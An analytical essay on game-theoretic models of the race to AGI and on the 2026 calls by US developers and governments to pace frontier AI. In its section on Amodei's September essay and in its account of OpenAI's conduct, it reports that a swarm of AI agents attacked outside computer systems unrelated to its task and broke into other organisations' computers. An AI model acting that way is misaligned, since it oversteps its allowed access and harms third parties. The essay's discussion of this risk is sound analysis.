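Power widens the prize gap more than growth does, because one side's gain in power is the other's loss. Suppose AGI is worth 5 in extra growth to the country that builds it and 4 to its rival, which can buy or copy the technology. The gap is only 1. If the winner also gains 3 in power at the loser's expense, the winner gets 8, the loser gets 1 and the gap is 7. A government that mainly wants growth therefore has much less reason to race than one that fears domination, even if both expect AGI to be enormously valuable.

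### Two RAND models

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published two models of a race between states. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the first, in which two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a benefit, A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later.

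Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls from 50 percent to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In an invented example, A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20 percent, so the left-hand side is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of cost.

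| Cost (c) | Both choose baseline | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4 |

When the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would get if neither did. When the cost is 3, they are in a coordination game, and a country should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to accelerate.

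Raising the cost further never rules out a race as an equilibrium. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the cost c, so the other can join without adding to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If one accelerating country created a cost of 3 and two created a cost of 5, joining the race would gain a country 1.8 but add 2 to its cost, so neither would accelerate.

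Other assumptions also favour racing. The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that even a country at the baseline pace is still building it, so it cannot represent a ban. It also assumes that governments decide how fast their companies go.

In a second version, the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is 1, and each country will accelerate permanently if it sees the other do so. Keeping to the baseline is worth 7. A country that cheats by accelerating first gets 7.8 if AGI arrives in that round, but can expect only 6 if it doesn't, because its rival then accelerates too. If income before AGI is the same at either pace, cheating is the better choice only if AGI is more than 56 percent likely to arrive before the rival can respond. Countries that can quickly detect cheating might therefore avoid a race even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.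 But if faster development also brings more income along the way, as it has for AI companies, cheating becomes more attractive.

The second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), has a bleaker result. The United States and China would achieve the most growth by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

A desire for power over a rival can lead countries to sabotage each other even when both would grow more by cooperating. Suppose, as an invented example, that each country grows by 4 if both cooperate and by 1 if both use sabotage. If only one uses sabotage, it grows by 3 and the other by 0. A country that cares only about its own growth would cooperate with a cooperative rival, since 4 is more than 3. But if it values its lead over the rival as much as its own growth, sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 6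 (3 for growth plus 3 for the lead), while cooperating is still worth 4. Against a rival that uses sabotage, it gets 1 by doing the same and −3 by cooperating. It will therefore choose sabotage whatever its rival does.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs to the model. All three make competition worse. The countries might have reason to cooperate only when the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, and they would then cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

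Repeated play helps cooperation in the first RAND model but harms it in the second. This may be because a country can deter cheating only if it will still be able to punish the cheater later. Weapons that could disarm the country would remove the threat of punishment and give both sides a reason to act first.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state may benefit from pausing development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically relevant field. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A pause is temporary, so one of them still wins eventually, but a state that pauses never causes a catastrophe if it wins.

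If the winning state avoids a catastrophe, it gets a payoff of 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser benefits as much as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. If the winner raced, it avoids a catastrophe with probability s. Both states get −C if a catastrophe occurs.

Suppose the states are equally capable, and a state that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that C is 0, so a catastrophe is only as bad as losing a race in which the winner takes everything. If both states pause, each can expect

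0.5 + 0.5(1 − W) = 1 − 0.5W.

A state that races against a pausing rival can expect

0.8s + 0.2(1 − W).

When a rival pauses, a state does better by racing only if its chance of avoiding catastrophe, s, is greater than 1 − 0.375W, where W is the winner's advantage. The threshold is 85 percent when W is 0.4 and 70 percent when W is 0.8.

If a catastrophe is worse than total defeat, the state needs to be safer, and the condition becomes

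s > 1 − 0.375W/(1 + C).

The paper's general formula gives the same result for equal states when a lone racer wins 80 percent of the time. In the full model, a lone racer's chance of winning depends on how much safety it gives up and how much luck matters. With the paper's standard 15 percent risk of catastrophe, that chance is 82 percent when luck matters little and 68 percent when luck matters more.

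A similar calculation shows when a state should pause even if its rival races:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost of catastrophe (C) | Race whatever the rival does if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is above | Pause whatever the rival does if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 85% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 92.5% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 85% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 97% | 89% |

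Between the two percentages, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. In the last row, a state that faced the standard 15 percent risk would pause even if its rival raced. This can't happen in the first RAND model, where both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. In the moratorium model, the danger comes only from the state that wins. A state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely, whereas if it raced too, neither state could win safely.

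An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose luck matters little, the winner takes everything, and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With the standard risk, the leader prefers to pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 1. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing against a paused leader, and it will do so as long as C is below about 3.7. So if C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. American opponents of a moratorium similarly fear that China would use an American pause to catch up.

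Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of public and scientific concern, but much weaker evidence that leaders put a high value on C. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

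The paper also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which it acknowledges is a limitation. A president who has to win elections may care more about next year's economy than about a disaster a decade away.

### How large is the winner's advantage?

Advocates of racing think the winner's advantage would be close to total. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in this race (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

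The case for racing rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it before anyone else gives a state a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is racing already or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second and fourth. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate countries that have only today's AI, but not a rival whose AI is almost as good. So the winner would need a large lead, which may be hard to get. If extra computing power brings diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs. Turning better AI into military power also takes time, since armies need large numbers of weapons and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

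A state that is behind can also act to close the gap. In mid-2025, AI companies' security was too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A state that feared a rival would soon dominate it might sabotage the rival's data centres or even bomb them. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from building it.

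Defenders of racing can answer some of these points. AI that speeds up its own development could turn a lead of months into a very large one before anyone could copy the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. But this argument about danger doesn't show that a leader who kept control would gain little. AI might also help developers protect their models from theft.

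Sabotage may be a weaker threat than it seems. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. If so, the leading country has less to fear from attack, which makes its lead more valuable.

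Nuclear weapons could nevertheless limit what the winner gains. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defence. Nobody could test such a complicated attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Even a much richer country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power. On this view, W is well below 1 for the United States and China, though it could be much higher for a country without nuclear weapons.

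Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, however. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack because it feared a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. An exaggerated belief about W can therefore start a race.

#### Does a smaller advantage remove the reason to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case with illustrative payoffs. They start with payoffs that advocates of racing might accept. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race because it is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone because winning may not bring domination.

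| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Racing is still weakly dominant in the last row, although they conclude from it that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Any chance that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice, unless the country's own choice affects what the rival does.

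Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because racing makes a rival more likely to race. With the payoffs in the last row, restraint is better if it reduces the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. For example, if China were 90 percent likely to race against a racing United States, the United States would be better off holding back only if doing so brought that chance below 60 percent. The case against racing therefore depends at least as much on how responsive the rival is as on the size of the winner's advantage.

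Experts also disagree about the dangers of speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A fast, transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, the downside of accelerating in the first RAND model is smaller than it looks. But a race also gives each side a reason to hide its progress, so a fast race may be hard to keep transparent.

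A government could also try to reduce the harm of losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. If this worked, the prize gap between winning and losing would narrow, and the United States would have less reason to race.

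### What the US government is pursuing

The US government describes its aim as winning. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, accepted the need for some guardrails but called losing the lead to China a national security threat, while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted action to slow development. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Congress was divided and inactive.

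Trump's remark implies a W close to 1. It may be partly rhetoric, but his government has also rejected a slowdown that leading American developers requested. RAND's assumption that governments set the pace therefore needs some adjustment for the United States. Companies there choose how fast to go, and the government influences them through rules and support, or by refusing to impose a limit binding on them all.

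Government spending is a poor measure of how much a state wants to win the race to AGI, because private companies and investors are already funding the race with hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw relatively little government investment in frontier AI and took this as a sign that no true AGI race was under way. But a government can help in other ways, such as supporting data centres, as Trump has done despite local opposition, or restricting rivals' access to technology. Abraham and colleagues note that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to limit that access.

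### Is China racing for AGI?

China's government also rejected the calls for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry called them fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many people in China saw the calls as an attempt to preserve the American lead. That suspicion makes sense for a country that is behind, because a pause that froze both sides in place would lock in its disadvantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing may require the leader to let the follower catch up, which Trump has said he does not want.

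China may have reasons other than building AGI for refusing to slow down. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on state control and on getting AI into every level of the economy. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing wants influence through cheap, open-weight models that people around the world will use. China's latest five-year plan centralises control over where companies build data centres, which Osaji sees as part of an effort to make such models cheaper to train.

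Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Chinese developers are trying to catch up in AI that can improve itself. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs thinks that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

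The two accounts are compatible if companies want AGI more than their government does. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

It is harder to tell whether China focuses on adoption by choice or because it lacks the means to race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to both government policy and constraints on the industry. A government that wants to race but lacks computing power may behave much like one that prefers cheap, useful models. If Chinese developers gained more computing power, how they used it would help to distinguish the two explanations. A shortage was probably holding them back if they used it mainly to train frontier models, with Beijing's encouragement, while adoption was probably the aim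 if they used it mainly to serve customers.

Recent diplomacy has not settled whether the United States and China will race to build AGI, since two governments can agree on military safeguards and still compete. At the White House on September 24, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Days before that meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slower development.

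Even if China mainly wants to adopt AI, the United States could draw it into a race. Suppose that in the first RAND model the cost of accelerating is 1, and the American payoffs stay at 10 for being first and 4 for being second. China also gets 10 for being first, but it is so good at adopting AI that being second is worth 8. If the United States kept to the baseline pace, China would too, because accelerating would gain it only 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6, less than the cost. But the United States would gain 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8 by accelerating, more than the cost, so it accelerates. Both countries then bear the cost whatever China does, so China gains 0.6 by accelerating too. China would stay out only if joining the race added more than 0.6 to the danger it faced.

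## Motives other than money, and how developers acted when they called for a slowdown

The people who run AI companies, like governments, want things from AGI other than profit. Some of these aims only give them a reason to hurry. For example, someone who hopes AI will cure cancer gets the cure whoever builds it. Other aims give them a reason to beat their rivals, such as keeping a particular rival they think would abuse AGI from building it first.

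### What founders have wanted

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a personal reason to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Hope that AGI will bring cures works like impatience. In the model of three racing firms from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month of delay lowers a firm's expected value by 0.25 percent because the benefits arrive later. If the firms cared enough about cures to raise that loss to 1 percent, a racing firm would accept another month of delay only if it cut the total hazard by 10.5 percent, up from 8.25 percent. Under a rule that slowed every firm equally, the required cut would rise from 0.25 to 1 percent. Eagerness for cures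 therefore changes a race only slightly, but it could greatly reduce how far developers would agree to slow down together.

Curiosity can keep people working on AI even when they expect it to do harm. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to *The New Yorker*. A curious researcher doesn't need to beat rivals who publish their work. But the leading developers keep many of their results private, so anyone who wants to know those results has to join one of these developers.

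#### The OpenAI emails

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made public emails that show founders distrusting particular people. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk wrote in 2016 that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be really bad news.

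In 2017 two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they shared his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. But they objected that Musk's terms for running OpenAI might let Musk do the same. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Unlike the benefits of a cure for cancer, prestige goes mostly to whoever is first or in charge, so it widens the prize gap between winning and losing.

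They were also thinking about money. Brockman's private notes from 2017, which also came out in the lawsuit, include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

These documents are better evidence of motive than public essays, because the writers didn't expect the public to read them. They are still not neutral. Altman wanted Musk's support in 2015 and knew Musk was afraid of Google, so the email may reflect Musk's fears more than Altman's.

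#### How distrust adds competitors

The belief that one's own group would build AGI more safely helped create several of the companies now racing. The forum essay *who aligns the alignment researchers* points out that DeepMind and OpenAI both began with explicit missions to build safe AI for everyone's benefit, and that both have since moved towards making a profit. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk left and later founded xAI. These founders started new companies because they distrusted an existing developer. If they had only wanted a share of the profits, they could have bought shares or taken a job instead.

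#### How much enmity there is

Enmity, or dread of a rival's success, can vary from rival to rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised very little enmity towards careful rivals. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. One trigger the charter suggests is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, which it can do without openly breaking the promise because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI.

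Amodei shows much more enmity towards authoritarian states than towards American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan asks companies in democracies to agree on a pace while the United States keeps restricting exports to China. A single value for enmity (e), as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, can't describe a developer that might willingly slow down alongside OpenAI but refuse if it thought China would catch up.

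### When fear of catastrophe protects safety

A group can dislike its rival and still refuse to cut safety. The 2018 forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives when this is true for two groups that divide fixed resources between safety and capability.

Let f be the group's chance of winning, s the chance that its AI is safe if it wins, and t the chance that the rival's AI is safe if the rival wins. A safe AI is worth a to the group if the group builds it and b if the rival does. An unsafe AI is worth 0, whoever builds it. The group can expect

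f·s·a + (1 − f)·t·b.

Moving resources from safety to capability raises f and lowers s. Differentiating and rearranging shows that the group gains from a small move only if

(percentage fall in s) / (percentage rise in f) < 1 − tb/(sa).

The right-hand side is the fraction of the value of winning that the group loses if its rival wins instead. If the group and its rival are equally safe, this fraction equals enmity.

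Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of winning and its AI is 80 percent likely to be safe. By cutting safety to 76 percent, a fall of one twentieth, it could raise its chance of winning to 55 percent, a rise of one tenth. The left-hand side is then 0.5. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the rival:

| Value of own safe AI | Value of rival's safe AI | Chance the rival's AI is safe | Right-hand side | Cut safety? |
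|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 80% | 0.40 | no |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 0.80 | yes |
| 100 | 92 | 80% | 0.08 | no |
| 100 | 92 | 30% | 0.66 | yes |
| 100 | 92 | 95% | −0.09 | no |

On a scale where catastrophe is 0, a group that values its own safe AI at 10 and its rival's at 2 should make the cut to safety. If it comes to see catastrophe as 90 points worse, those values become 100 and 92. It still prefers winning by 8 points, but that preference is now small compared with its fear of an unsafe AI, so it doesn't cut safety.

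The same fear has the opposite effect if the group thinks its rival is careless. If the rival's AI is only 30 percent likely to be safe, the group should cut its own safety to improve its chance of winning, but if that likelihood is 95 percent, the group would rather lose. A developer's opinion of its rivals' competence can therefore matter more than its opinion of their values, and founders who care only about safety have a reason to race if they think everyone else is careless.

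But they don't have a reason to become as careless as their rivals. Suppose a group doesn't mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe. It has a 10 percent chance of winning with an AI that is 80 percent safe, against a rival whose AI is 20 percent safe. Copying the rival completely would raise the group's chance of winning to 50 percent, and each step towards that would raise its chance and lower its AI's safety in proportion.

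| The group | Its chance of winning | Safety of its AI | Chance that AGI turns out safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its standards | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Goes part of the way | 25% | 57.5% | 29% |
| Copies its rival | 50% | 20% | 20% |

A group does best to stop cutting once its chance of winning reaches 25 percent, however reckless its rival is. If its chance is already higher, it should cut nothing. The essay's author first got a different answer and accepted this one after a reader found the mistake.

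Armstrong and colleagues found much stronger pressure to cut safety because in their model the developer with the best score always wins, so a tiny cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory, which is worth almost any small risk. When luck matters, a tiny cut only slightly improves the chance of winning. Another reader objected that the essay leaves out the main commercial pressure, which is that each improvement in capability brings in money for the next one. A developer that holds back this year may have fewer researchers next year, so caution sets it back more than the formula accounts for.

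### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders thought they could be both careful and competitive. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can adopt, attracts staff who care about responsible practices, and publishes detailed analyses of AI's risks to help the public oversee the industry. Its rivals then have commercial reasons to copy it.

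Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The recruitment effect is plausible when a few hundred researchers are valuable enough for companies to compete over, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of conversations at other companies.

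Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best company's standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't justify the added racing. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

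Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's example would have to reduce risk to offset its entry into the race. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing firms and 75 percent with three, because each firm races harder when there are three. To bring the risk back to the two-firm level, the third firm's example would have to cut the total hazard by almost half.

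Rivals would also use part of any safety improvement to move faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive for everyone and the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, however, the firms respond by raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

These numbers depend on the model's very high baseline risk and on the assumption that nobody else would have taken the third firm's place. Anthropic's existence looks much better if its researchers and investors would otherwise have strengthened a less careful company. Neither side can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the argument over whether it has made the race safer is hard to settle.

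### What developers promised in 2026

Between July and November 2026, employees and chief executives made public statements in favour of slowing down or controlling AI development. Few of these statements included a promise to slow down.

| Date | Statement | Promise | Binding? | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | None; asks the US government to act | No | No |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Only Anthropic's word | No |
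| September 12 | Altman's and Musk's replies | None | No | No |
| September 29 | White House accord | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | No | No |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | A delay to one model and a 14-day wait before using new ones for research | Only Anthropic's word | Yes, at Anthropic |

#### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or make any promises about their own work.

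The request had surprising signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need a way to coordinate. This reason fits the coordination game well, because a public list of names helps developers who want restraint but doubt that their rivals do.

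The statement doesn't show how many employees disagreed or declined to sign. Many signatories probably own shares in their companies, so a real slowdown could cost them money, but signing required very little sacrifice.

#### Amodei's September essay

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

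Amodei now expected that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could use the time to study models that do misbehave. In Gan's terms, a month of delay had become more valuable. That can change what a developer wants even if the prize, the developer's funding and its rivals stay the same.

His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators get ongoing access to each company, much like employees, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
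- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that developers would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

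#### Altman and Musk

The same day, two rivals backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Neither reply included a date, a limit or a change of plan.

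#### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes AI chips. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment and block cyberattacks
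- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs

The companies had already adopted several of these practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but it is voluntary and carries no penalties. The accord mentions that laws might follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for AI safety.

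### Why better audits may not slow a race

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it cannot slow the race. A firm that audits its models thoroughly still gains as much as before by finishing a month ahead of its rivals, and still bears only part of the danger it creates. This would remain true even if Congress turned all four layers into law, because the law would hold companies to their safety controls without limiting their speed.

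Audits could still make AI safer at any speed of development. They might lead companies to spend more on safety research, and auditors might catch dangerous models before release. Gan's model includes the effect on safety spending but leaves out how well auditors do their work.

It also leaves out what audits might make possible later. Pacing is easier to sustain when companies can quickly detect a breach, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step towards being able to check for breaches. So an accord that has no effect on the race now could still prepare for an effective one later.

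A speed limit would require auditors to check different things and report to different people. The accord asks them to verify safety controls, not to measure how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. A speed limit might also raise competition-law problems, because rivals would be agreeing to delay their products. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't show that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

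### Conduct after September

On the day its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, OpenAI launched many products designed to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu also notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. During the launch event, *The New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

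Release dates show no slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, and Google kept updating its Gemini models. But developers plan and train models months before releasing them, so they probably decided on most of these releases before Amodei's first essay. A slowdown that began in September might not affect releases until well into 2027.

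Spending figures arrive late too. Anthropic's latest accounts end the day after the companies signed the accord, so its fourth-quarter accounts will be the first to cover the months that followed. Until then, the best clue is Anthropic's long-term computing commitments, which grew in November. But the company could use that computing power for safety research as well as for racing.

Measured progress is no better as a test of whether developers slowed down. The capability scores in the OpenRouter study end in October. At the end of November, Amodei still wrote that everything was happening faster, and Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Any slowdown by then would have been in Anthropic's work on a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

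#### Anthropic's delay

In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft, and he said no particular incident had caused the delay. If progress on safety and security isn't good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

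Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. Rojas adds that the company delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own use of one model while it did more tests.

At the frontier's recent pace, a six-week delay could leave a developer about 0.12 standard deviations of capability behind. In the OpenRouter study's model, falling this far behind would reduce a developer's market share from 27 percent to about 21 percent until it caught up. The actual loss should be smaller, because most large customers switch more slowly than OpenRouter's and because smaller research projects are continuing. Amodei expects these projects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

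Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time.

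The wait slows Anthropic more when its new models are more useful to researchers. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, using the old one for 14 days puts the company a little over two days behind. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait puts the company a week behind, and a 60-day wait would put it a month behind. The rule therefore causes almost no delay when AI contributes little to research, and more delay as AI's contribution and the danger the rule addresses grow.

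### Incentives, mission or publicity

A company that cared only about profit would probably ask for limits that also bound its rivals, and would act alone only where doing so barely reduced its profits. That describes what happened in September well. Anthropic acted alone on evaluators, which hardly slow it down, and put off limits on progress pending agreement from its rivals and governments. Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown but announced no action.

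But a company devoted to safety might have done the same. In Gan's model, one firm's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A chief executive who believed this and thought rivals were more careless could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first. September's events are therefore weak evidence of whether profit or mission matters more to Anthropic.

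Developers' calls for a slowdown provide slightly more evidence about publicity as a motive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for restraint. A company in that position would clearly benefit from a reputation for being more responsible than its rivals. It would also benefit from any slowdown that kept the companies in their current order.

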